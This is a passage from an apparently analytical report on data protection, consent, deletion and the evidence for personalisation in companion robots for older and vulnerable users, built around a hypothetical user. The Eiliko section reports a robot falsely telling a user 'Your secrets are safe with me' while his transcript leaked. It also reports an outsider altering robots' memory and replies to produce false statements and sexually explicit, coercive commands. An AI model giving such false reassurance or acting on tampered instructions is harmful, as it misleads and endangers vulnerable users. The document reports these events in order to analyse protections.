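Insurers are a more distant worry. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a guide to ethical concerns about robots, reports that focus group participants feared that data from elderly care centres could go to insurance companies or third parties without benefiting the residents, though this is not a documented case. Hanne's agreement to the use of her data for better conversation would not let Example Robotics sell her mood labels to an insurer, because that is a new purpose and concerns her health. But an insurer could ask Hanne herself, since the GDPR lets her take a copy of the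 data she provided, and a discount might persuade her to hand it over.

### The Eiliko case

In October 2026 The Verge reported that the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations between people and Eiliko, a small talking robot made by Energize Lab (summarised in TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots*, 2026). The conversations appeared to cover all 68,000 robots in active use, about 190 per robot. The US was the largest source of the data, and over 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children.

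Energize Lab's software had analysed the conversations and built profiles containing names, ages, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits, which the company stored with email and IP addresses. The profile of a 52-year-old customer service worker included the statements that she "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". Azdoufal could also search the conversations, and a search for "suicide" returned passages in which users asked about death.

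To test this with a new user, The Verge's reporter Sean Hollister bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Within minutes, Azdoufal had the complete transcript. When Hollister asked the robot during the conversation whether it ever told anyone else what he told it, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," according to LiFO's Greek-language article *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026).

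That answer was false, and probably nobody at the company wrote it. A language model can produce a reassuring sentence without any information about how the company's servers work. Makers should therefore write fixed answers to questions about data and have the robot always use them.

Anyone on the web could also access photographs of children and short sound recordings, including one with a baby crying in the background. Azdoufal could change the robot's memory and replies too. Hollister's Eiliko called him Martha, told him that his parents had died in a car accident and said that the Earth was flat. In a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, so some safeguards held. Azdoufal said that an attacker could have made similar changes to every robot at once.

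For Hanne, this second weakness could be worse than the first. If a robot told her that her daughter had died, or that she had already taken her tablets, she might believe it, and by the next day she might remember only the distress.

The profiles also make a leak of conversations more harmful, because a thief can look up everyone the software has marked as isolated without reading all 190 transcripts. TechSpot points out that such details could help criminals choose people to scam. Some of the labels are wrong, but that hardly makes the profiles less useful for this purpose.

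Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data. The company can store conversations in China, according to TechSpot, but the GDPR still applies to it if it offers the robots to people in the EU. Unauthorised access is a breach even when a well-meaning researcher gains it. A company must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission has rescinded a policy requiring health apps and smart devices to warn users when someone breaches their medical data, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

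Eiliko wasn't the first such case in 2026. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes a January leak at Bondu, an AI toy maker that fixed the flaw after researchers found it. Thacker (2026) reports in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that he could see each child's name, birth date, likes and dislikes, the names of family members, the goals parents had set, and earlier conversations that Bondu kept to give its language model context. Bondu held nearly all of this data because the toy adapts to the child.

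In December 2026, Amazon removed many AI toys from its store and announced strict checks for new ones (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*).

### Duties that remain after consent

Example Robotics would have to limit what data it collects, delete it on time and protect it even if Hanne told the robot, "Keep everything, I don't mind." These duties don't depend on consent, so she cannot waive them.

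Data minimisation limits what goes into the profile. A robot can keep a user company without storing a judgement like "has difficulty trusting family members". Storage limitation restricts how long the data is kept. A person who talks to a robot once a day has 190 conversations in about six months. If the maker deletes each one after 30 days, a leak exposes only the last 30.

The GDPR requires protection against unauthorised changes, so the security duty covers what the robot says as well as what the company stores. The measures must match the risk, and the regulation mentions encryption and regular testing. Outsiders often find security flaws, so a company also needs to give them a way to report them. Higginbotham (2026), in *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics*, reports that 84% of 80 manufacturers give security researchers an easy way to contact them. Since September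 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 it will also require them to provide a contact address.

Article 25 of the GDPR also requires data protection by design and by default. The maker must build in safeguards when it decides how the robot will work. The robot's default settings must limit it to the data each purpose needs and must not make anyone's data accessible to an indefinite number of people. Putting photographs of children at public web addresses clearly breaks this rule.

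Article 25 tells controllers to take account of cost and the state of the art. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* describes the result as a qualified duty whose flaws will probably limit its effect on how developers build systems. This criticism is fair when the choice is expensive, such as whether to run a language model inside the robot, but it is less troubling for basic security, because no maker could seriously argue that protecting its database costs too much.

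### An impact assessment for Hanne's robot

Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to write a data protection impact assessment before using data in a way that is likely to create a high risk. European regulators list nine warning signs and say that two are normally enough to require an assessment. Hanne's robot shows at least four, since it rates people, handles health data, serves vulnerable users and uses new technology.

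The assessment has to cover the planned uses, whether they are necessary and proportionate, the risks to people and the measures against those risks. Example Robotics may find that it can't justify analysing Hanne's face and voice as necessary, and may then change the robot before it goes on sale.

The part on risks might begin like this. The ratings are judgements, and they describe the robot without safeguards.

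| Risk to Hanne | Likelihood and harm | Measures | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads her profile | Possible; severe | Encryption, names stored apart from profiles, few staff with access, outside testing, short storage | Her list of facts and the last 30 days of conversation |
| Someone changes what the robot says | Unlikely; severe | Tablet times kept on the robot, a warning to the company when instructions change | New kinds of attack |
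| The software calls her low when she isn't | Near certain; moderate | Tests on people her age, labels she can see and delete | Systematic misreading of her resting face |
| The language-model company keeps or reuses her words | Likely; moderate | A contract against reuse, a short log period, no name or address in requests | Health details in the remarks themselves |
| The robot records her visitors | Near certain; varies | Visitor mode | Whatever they say before the robot notices them |
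| The maker uses her low moods to sell to her | Possible; moderate to severe | No link between mood data and sales software | Hard for outsiders to check |
| The company closes, or Hanne dies | Certain in the end; moderate | Deletion that needs nobody's instruction | Copies that other people hold |

Where appropriate, the controller must ask the people concerned, or their representatives, for their views. Hanne, for example, might well rate the third row higher than an engineer would. If the risk is still high after all the measures, the maker has to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. A care home that chooses what the robot monitors needs its own assessment, because shared lounges and night staff create risks that don't exist in Hanne's kitchen.

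Unfortunately, the GDPR does not require companies to publish these documents. A one-page summary would let a buyer compare two robots on data protection as well as appeal.

### A robot that stores one kind of number

The surest way to protect users' data is to collect little of it. *Systematic Hydration Rounds Versus a Socially Assistive Robot to Promote Fluid Intake* (Vallès-Carvajal, Selva-Pareja and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot called Temi that reminded residents of a Spanish nursing home to drink. Temi had a camera and a microphone, but it recorded no sound or video and used its sensors only to navigate. It recorded only what each resident drank, which staff entered on its screen. Photographs, taken with consent, helped staff select the right resident.

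The robot still personalised its feedback. Twice a day it compared each resident's fluid intake with a target of 1,500 millilitres, then congratulated those who had reached it and encouraged the others. Someone who stole its records would learn how much a resident drank, which is health data, but little about whom she trusts.

Residents on the robot's two floors drank about 354 millilitres a day less than those on the floors where staff gave the reminders, after the researchers adjusted for earlier intake and for how much help people needed. The study covered one home for one month, and one group recorded drinks on paper while the other used the robot's screen. It did not compare the robot with one that stores more data, so we can't tell whether the modest data collection caused the result. A robot like this could remind Hanne to drink but could not ask about her sister.

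### Technical measures and their limits

A maker that wants conversation and memory has to store more than a drinks record, but it can choose where and in what form.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | One leak that exposes every customer | Theft or resale of the robot; weaker language models |
| Features instead of recordings | Anyone watching or hearing the original | Labels, transcripts and voice signatures |
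| Automatic expiry | Old data piling up | Conclusions drawn before the data expired |
| Federated learning | The maker collecting raw data for training | Updates that can reveal individuals |

Processing data on the robot can limit how many people a single breach affects. To read 68,000 people's conversations, a thief would have to break into 68,000 robots, unless the maker can still access them all remotely. However, a home robot has less computing power than a data centre, so it runs a smaller model, which may miss more of what users tell it. The data on the robot also needs to be encrypted, because someone may eventually sell the robot.

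Moxie, an American robot for children aged 5 to 10, shows how a maker can keep features extracted from recordings instead of the recordings themselves. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, the robot turned pictures of the child into "Facial Expression Datapoints", deleted the originals and sent the datapoints to its maker, Embodied. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reports that the parent chose a key that anonymised all data sent to the cloud, so even Embodied could not tell whose it was.

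Storing emotion scores is better than storing video, but the scores are emotional data too, and a year of daily scores can reveal more about a child than a clip of one smile. A transcript in which a child gives her name and school identifies her even without the key that links records to names. If the original recordings are deleted, a child whose mood the software wrongly scored as low has no evidence to correct it with.

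An expiry date on data works only if it also applies to the conclusions drawn from that data. Suppose Hanne's mood labels are deleted after 90 days, but the language model has already written "tends to be low in winter" into her list of facts, which has no expiry date. The software should record which data each fact came from, so that the fact expires with that data.

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the raw data. Each robot improves a copy of the model at home and sends back only the changes, and a server averages them. But averages can leak. Imagine a care home with three such robots, where the server publishes only the average score for jokes. With Hanne's robot included the average is 0.42. She leaves, and the average of the other two is 0.40. Anyone who saw both numbers can work out her score:

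3 × 0.42 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.46

With 10,000 robots, rounding would hide her departure. But a real model has millions of numbers instead of the one in this example, so each update carries much more information. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from such updates. Makers can encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum, and add random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, often most of all for unusual users, and software already reads older faces badly. The maker still needs Hanne's consent because it is using her robot and her data for its own purpose.

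### What deletion reaches

By the time Hanne withdraws consent, her data are in several places. If no other legal ground for processing them applies, Article 17 of the GDPR entitles her to have them deleted.

| Copy | What the maker does | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings and conversations | Deletes them | The short clip that proves she consented |
| Profile | Deletes facts and labels, and anything drawn from them | Facts that rest on another ground, such as bin day |
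| Learned preferences | Resets her joke score of 0.46 to the starting value | Her share of an average over many users |
| Language-model company | Orders deletion | Logs that a court has told it to keep |
| Ambulance service, after a fall | Tells it about the deletion | Records it must keep by law |
| Backups | Lets them expire | Everything, for a few weeks |
| Trained models | Depends on the model | Possibly something she said |

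The maker must reset the joke score separately, since deleting the videos leaves the 0.46 in place.

Deleted data can remain in backups after the promised deletion date. If Example Robotics deletes a conversation after 30 days and keeps each backup for 35, the last backup containing that conversation survives until day 65. The ICO accepts this delay if the company puts the data beyond use in the meantime and is open about it. Hanne's booklet should therefore say "30 days, and up to 35 more in backups". The company also needs a list of deletions to reapply if it restores a backup, or it will restore her old mood labels too.

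Trained models are the hardest case. In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB says that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Example Robotics can keep its model after Hanne withdraws if the model passes that test. Otherwise the model still contains personal data, and the company needs a lawful ground to keep storing it.

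Retraining the model without Hanne's data is certain to remove it, but takes a lot of computing. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule and colleagues, proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If there are 20 equal parts and Hanne's data is in one of them, only that part's model has to be retrained, on 5% of the data. The method suits small models, such as one that recognises smiles, better than large language models. Filters can stop a model from repeating her words, but the model may still contain them.

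Authorities can do more than any user, and the EDPB's opinion allows them to order a company to delete a model built on unlawful data. In the US, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' permission. To protect Hanne in practice, Example Robotics should tell her, before she agrees to training, that it may be unable to remove her remarks afterwards.

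### When the company closes

Embodied's *Privacy policy* (2023) told parents that the company cared about their privacy and wanted them to be fully informed. A year later, Embodied ran out of money. Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports that a backer had withdrawn at short notice and that most families could expect no refund for the 800-dollar robot.

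Embodied's *Closing FAQs* said that Moxie could not work without the company's servers and would probably stop within days. The company supplied a letter to help parents explain this to their children. It also said that it would have no staff left for support.

Heise reports that Embodied promised to delete the data it had stored online. This was the right promise, but parents had no obvious way to check that the company kept it, and soon had nobody to ask. A failing company also has a reason to keep its data, which may be among the few things it can still sell. After the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a non-profit led by its co-founder bought the business along with customers' data.

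In the EU, whoever winds up the company would generally take over its duties, and a buyer could not use Hanne's mood labels for its own purposes without asking her. Those rules offer little protection if the administrator has no money and no engineers. While it is financially healthy, Example Robotics could set aside money for deletion and name an outside firm to delete the data and confirm this in writing. The robot should also have a reset button that works offline, since the servers that normally send the reset command may be gone.

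### When the owner dies

The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, though member states may make their own rules. Denmark's law protects people's data for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions about theirs. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that parents could inherit access to their dead daughter's Facebook account.

If a court treated a robot's account the same way, Hanne's daughter could read every conversation, including remarks about herself. She would also see the mood labels that Hanne refused to let the robot send her. Living people in the records, such as the neighbour who mentioned her chemotherapy, keep their rights but may not know the records exist.

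According to Sweatman, Clara Xie, a doctoral student from the University of Calgary, is doing a participatory study at the University of Manitoba that asks older people what should happen to a companion robot, and the private information it holds, after its owner dies. "We don't know the answers," Xie told him. The study had no results to report in October 2026.

A maker can already fix an obvious fault in Hanne's booklet. Under its terms, the company keeps facts and scores until she deletes them or returns the robot, so if she dies and the robot goes into a cupboard, the company keeps them indefinitely. A better rule would have the company delete the profile after, say, six months without use, and first warn the household without revealing what the profile contains.

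On another quiet morning, while Hanne can still decide, the robot could ask her: "When you die, should Example Robotics delete its data about you, or give some of it to someone?" She might want her daughter to have the stories about her late husband and nobody to have the rest. The company can do this only if it has stored the stories separately from the mood labels.

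## What personalisation gives vulnerable users and what it costs them

Hanne could let Example Robotics keep her stories, her joke scores and a guess at her mood for every evening, or she could refuse all of that and have a robot that reminds her to take her tablets. How much she would lose by refusing depends on how much the robot's adapting to her helps her.

To find out whether personalisation benefits vulnerable users, researchers need to compare a robot that adapts with the same robot when it doesn't. Few have done this. Most trials compare having a robot with not having one, and even the benefits of having a robot are uncertain.

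### Whether robots help at all

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 people, from older adults with dementia to autistic children. They pooled the results in seven areas, including depression, agitation and quality of life. Only a broad measure of psychiatric symptoms in dementia and similar conditions improved by a statistically significant amount (0.44 standard deviations). That result was no longer significant in five of six checks that each left out one trial. In all seven areas, the range of effects they would expect in a new setting included no benefit.

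The comparison groups in these trials received usual care, another activity, a switched-off robot or a place on a waiting list, so even a strong result would not show that adapting to the user had helped. *Toward better technology for social health in dementia* gives a more positive figure, reporting that 75% of 36 randomised trials of technologies that can be personalised found some benefit. But those trials also tested the whole product, and a robot that can be personalised may help for reasons unrelated to personalisation.

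The review *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* describes a trial in which autistic children received therapy with a real dog, therapy with a robot dog or no treatment. As a group, the children with the real dog gained most in emotional attunement and regulation, although some children responded strongly to the robot. The review suggests that fitting the therapy to the child may matter more than choosing between a dog and a robot. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

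### The same robot with and without adaptation

The longest direct comparison comes from a heart clinic in Bogotá. *Personalised socially assistive robot for cardiac rehabilitation* (Irfan, Céspedes and colleagues, 2022) followed patients through an 18-week exercise programme of two treadmill sessions a week. One group exercised with sensors only. A second group also had the robot NAO, which encouraged them and reacted to their pulse and posture. For a third group, NAO also recognised each patient, recalled their last session and tracked their attendance.

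The faster the heart slows down after exercise, the better the recovery is going. Between the first six sessions and the last six, this clinical measure improved by 136% with the ordinary robot, more than the 110% with the personalised one. It improved by 68% with sensors alone, which was not statistically significant.

Only six patients finished the programme with the personalised robot, partly because the pandemic stopped the study. At the start, more than half of the patients who finished with the ordinary robot were obese, while none of the six were, so the ordinary robot's patients may have had more room to improve.

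Irfan and colleagues conclude that personalisation helped keep patients engaged and motivated. They measured engagement partly by how often patients looked at the robot, but they added filming only for the personalised group, so the groups are hard to compare directly. They also report that patients thought less of the robot when its sensors or recognition software failed, and personalisation gives a robot more to get wrong.

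Researchers have directly tested emotion reading with people like Hanne at least once. In 2018, ten residents of a senior living facility in Colorado, aged 65 to 93 and with signs of early dementia, talked to a robot called Ryan twice a week for three weeks. In half of the sessions, Ryan estimated their feelings from their faces and words, chose sympathetic replies and smiled back. In the other half, it followed a script and showed no facial expressions.

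People's answers averaged 4.1 words with the responsive version of Ryan and 3.7 with the other, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Their median mood rating rose from 7 to 9 out of 10 during a session, whichever version they used. The responsive version both read emotions and showed them, so the researchers could not tell which ability had made people talk more. Several residents praised Ryan's smile, which the robot can show without a camera.

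The evidence for memory is somewhat better. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, asked 43 people, mostly students, for six details such as a comfort food and a hobby. A week later, each person watched two videos of a humanoid robot head called Kim. In one, Kim suggested ordering pizza, and in the other it suggested the comfort food that the participant had named, such as ramen. People rated the robot with a memory as more sociable (4.40 against 3.77 on a seven-point scale) and no more disturbing. Overall, 27 preferred the version with a memory and 16 preferred the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

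The details were harmless, and participants had typed them in themselves. The biggest gain was in how trustworthy the robot seemed (4.09 against 3.21). That is a little awkward for data protection, because people trusted the version that held more information about them.

*M2HRI* (2026) also reports that long-term memory makes robots better at recalling facts and noticing preferences. It made conversation only slightly more natural, because a robot can follow a conversation within a session without it. Exchanges without long-term memory were coherent but impersonal.

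The evidence on coaching is more limited. In a very small pilot, *StretchBot* (2026) compared a robot that adapted its stretching guidance with one that followed a script. The adaptive version scored much higher for adaptability (3.67 against 1.67) and for pointing out relevant objects (4.67 against 1.33), the same for clarity and slightly lower for naturalness. People noticed the adaptation, but these ratings do not show whether it improved their stretching. Axelsson and colleagues' coaching studies also collected opinions and did not test outcomes.

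In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019), autistic children rated a robot that adapted to them at home. One of the lowest ratings came from the highest-performing child, for whom even the hardest level was too easy. The ratings measure how adaptable the robot seemed, but the study had no version that didn't adapt to compare them with.

These studies indicate that a robot seems warmer when it remembers what people have said, and that adapting to people may hold their attention. None of the studies shows that guessing people's moods improves their health. Most of these robots were far less capable than today's, and Ryan could only choose from prewritten lines, so the benefit may be larger now, but only a proper trial could show that.

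### What people accept

Green, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, surveyed 116 people online about robots for dementia care: 90 relatives and friends who provide care, 11 people with dementia, 11 professional carers and 4 managers or other providers. All four groups found it acceptable for a robot to keep data for personalisation.

Professionals stressed privacy and the right to consent. People with dementia and their families also wanted consent, but many put safety first. One person with dementia wanted sound and video recordings that could reveal elder abuse, and one relative wanted spot checks on paid carers. Professionals may care more about privacy partly because of their legal duties, but in a care home the robot would film them too.

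Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed 23 residents, staff, relatives and bystanders about a robot that would collect residents of a Swiss nursing home and walk them to therapy. Participants mentioned individual treatment more often than almost any other value. Where it conflicted with privacy, however, they put privacy first, because they feared leaks and didn't trust the robot to handle personal information well.

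The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies asked different people about different things:

| | Green and colleagues | Zhong and Schmiedel |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Mostly family carers, mostly in Australia | Mostly staff and residents of one Swiss home |
| Which data | Stored preferences and monitoring, for a stated purpose | Life history, family and health, as topics of conversation |
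| How | Online survey with fixed options and comments | Interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, and group discussions |

The kind of data probably matters most. A robot that stores Hanne's liking for waltzes is different from one that asks about her daughter's divorce in a corridor. Residents in the Swiss home seemed willing to share their hobbies and former jobs with the robot, but all the relatives objected to its having information about the family. One carer thought that family and health should not come up in hallway conversations.

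It also matters where the robot got the information. A bystander was happy for it to use what she had told it herself, but not what someone else had entered in advance. By that standard, the words "mild memory loss", which Hanne's daughter typed in, are more troubling than anything Hanne tells the robot herself.

The studies' methods also affected the answers. Green and colleagues gave the people with dementia a simpler scale without the option "borderline acceptable", so anyone with mixed feelings had to choose yes, no or no opinion. They also recruited through social media and research platforms, which probably attracted people who like technology. In the Swiss home, participants had time to imagine what could go wrong. Neither sample is large enough to show what older people in general want.

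Leite and Lehman studied the same question with children in *The Robot Who Knew Too Much* (2016). If Emil's rabbit asks him in front of a friend whether he is still afraid of the dark, it has remembered correctly, but Emil may never tell it anything again. A robot that talks to children needs to know who else is listening, or else avoid mentioning such memories whenever it is unsure.

### The case for letting people have it

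Strict privacy rules can leave lonely people with no one to talk to. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody reports it, but it is already happening, while a data leak may never occur.

Some older people want a robot that responds to their feelings. In *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, one man hoped a robot would ask enough questions that "you can talk out everything you feel". Another wondered whether it could show empathy when a relative was ill. Participants found the robot's existing voice insensitive.

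The storytelling robot tested by Hsu and colleagues shows how emotion reading could help users. When someone looked confused, a hidden operator made the robot repeat its question or move on. Hsu and colleagues want a future robot to notice confusion by itself, and to stop the activity and listen when someone mentions a friend who has died.

If Hanne wants this, it is strange to overrule her to protect her autonomy. A rule that applies only to old or ill people would protect them by taking away a choice that everyone else has.

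This is a good argument against banning personalised companions, but the law lets Hanne have a robot that guesses her mood if she gives explicit consent. The argument is stronger two years later, when she may enjoy being remembered but nobody has the authority to consent for her. Even then, it depends on how much she benefits, and the trials do not yet show that mood reading helps much.

### The case for protection that does not depend on choice

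Refusing personalisation is easy for people with busy social lives, but someone who spends long evenings alone could lose the only company that asks about her sister if she turns off the robot's memory. The people who most need the robot therefore find it hardest to refuse, and they are also likely to tell it the most. Safeguards that rely on users refusing will fail the people they were meant to protect.

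In the Swiss interviews, one resident was convinced that whatever residents told the robot would stay confidential. Carers generally agreed, but made an exception for information about residents' physical and mental condition. A resident who doesn't know that staff expect to receive this information can't refuse to share it. Zhong and Schmiedel also suggest that residents expected the robot to act in their best interests because they depend on others for so much.

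The law already limits choice in other unequal relationships. Employees can't sign away their right to a safe workplace, because if they could, employers would ask every applicant to do so. The same reasoning supports a rule that robot makers may not sell mood data or use it to time sales offers, even with the user's consent.

One objection to this argument is that need doesn't make people incapable of choosing, any more than fondness for the robot does. The argument therefore works best as a case for minimum protections that nobody can waive, such as the maker's duty to keep data secure, with people free to make their own choices beyond that. It doesn't justify refusing Hanne a robot that remembers her, and telling her that she is too lonely to decide would be rather insulting.

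### How much of the trade-off comes from design

Both arguments rest on the assumption that Hanne must give up data to get help. Zhong and Schmiedel question this. They recommend that the robot talk about what is happening now, discuss personal topics only if the resident raises them, and avoid sensitive ones such as family. If it detects that someone feels unwell, it should ask before telling the staff. They proposed these rules after the interviews and didn't test whether residents would enjoy such conversations as much.

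As a rough test, suppose Example Robotics makes one change at a time to Hanne's robot. The company could stop inferring her mood, do all the processing on the robot, or delete what it learns about her after 30 days.

| What Hanne gets | No mood inference | Processing on the robot only | 30-day memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, if stored separately |
| Fall detection | Unchanged | Unchanged, though the emergency call must leave the house | Unchanged |
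| Conversation | Responds to what she says | Simpler, with more misunderstandings | Unchanged |
| Recalling her sister's visit | Unchanged | More gaps | Works for recent visits |
| Jokes and music she likes | Works if the robot asks her | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Stories about her late husband | Unchanged | More gaps | Lost, unless she asks the robot to keep them |
| Noticing sadness she doesn't mention | Lost | No more accurate than before | Works, but without long-term trends |
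| Messages to her daughter about mood | Lost | Possible, but each message leaves the house | Possible |

Hanne keeps most of what she likes about the robot even if it does not infer her mood. It can ask "Did you enjoy that one?" and use her answer as the reward in the rule that chooses its jokes. Asking would also stop it from misreading her closed eyes when she listens to music she loves. If she says that she misses her husband, a language model can reply kindly to her words without saving a label for her mood. She loses the messages to her daughter about her mood, which she had already refused.

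Turning off mood inference is harder than it sounds, because it can be part of the memory. Whenever Kim stores a remark, a language model also rates how pleasant and how agitated the speaker seemed. Kim then uses those ratings to decide which memories to bring up:

score = 50 × similarity + strength

strength = (3 × newness + 2 × ln(1 + times used) + 1.5 × recent use) × (1 + 0.5 × emotion)

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches what the person has just said. Newness falls from 1 to 0 over ten days, and recent use falls from 1 to 0 over the twenty days after the robot last used the memory. Emotion is 0 for a neutral remark and about 1 for a strongly emotional one. A new remark about the bins would have a strength of 4.5, and one about the death of Hanne's husband 6.75. A maker could switch off the camera analysis and truthfully say that the robot no longer reads Hanne's face,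 even though its memory system would still score how emotional her remarks about her husband's death are.

Some processing can already be done on the robot. Kim recognises and produces speech on its own computer board and keeps its memories in a local database, but it still relies on OpenAI's models to turn remarks into numbers for searching those memories and to write replies. A maker who advertises "local memory" may therefore still send every remark abroad. A robot that also ran its own language model would need more expensive hardware, and price is already a barrier. Green and colleagues call the robotic seal Paro, at 8,500 Australian dollars, prohibitively expensive for many organisations and individuals. If robots that keep data private cost more, poorer users will end up with ones that send their data away.

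Limiting a robot's memory to 30 days loses less personalisation than one might expect. The details that made Kim seem warmer were a week old, and the heart patients' robot recalled the previous session, usually a few days earlier. Under the joke rule, if the robot tells a joke every evening, everything older than the last 30 jokes has a combined weight of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so forgetting it would hardly change the robot's estimate of Hanne's taste in jokes.

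If the robot kept no history of a user, it would have no record that her husband died in March or of a story she told it last summer. She could instead have it keep only the memories she chooses, by saying "Remember that one," though someone with memory loss may forget to ask.

Once the 30 days are up, the robot must also delete the memory. In Kim's formula, a memory the robot has never used has a strength of 0 after twenty days, but it stays in the database. If Hanne mentions her husband again and the similarity is 0.7, the memory scores 35 and the robot may well retrieve it. The term for the number of uses never fades, so after four uses a strongly emotional memory keeps a strength of about 4.8, and a neutral one 3.2. Similarity usually matters more than strength, so this difference mostly has an effect when two memories are about equally similar, and then it favours the painful one. A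 maker who describes this as "forgetting" would mislead Hanne.

Design removes much of the trade-off for Hanne now, because she can tell the robot what she likes, what to keep and how she feels. It helps much less two years later, when she can no longer put sadness into words. The robot may then have to rely on her face and voice alone, at the point when her consent is weakest. The software already misreads older faces, and it may be least reliable at this stage.
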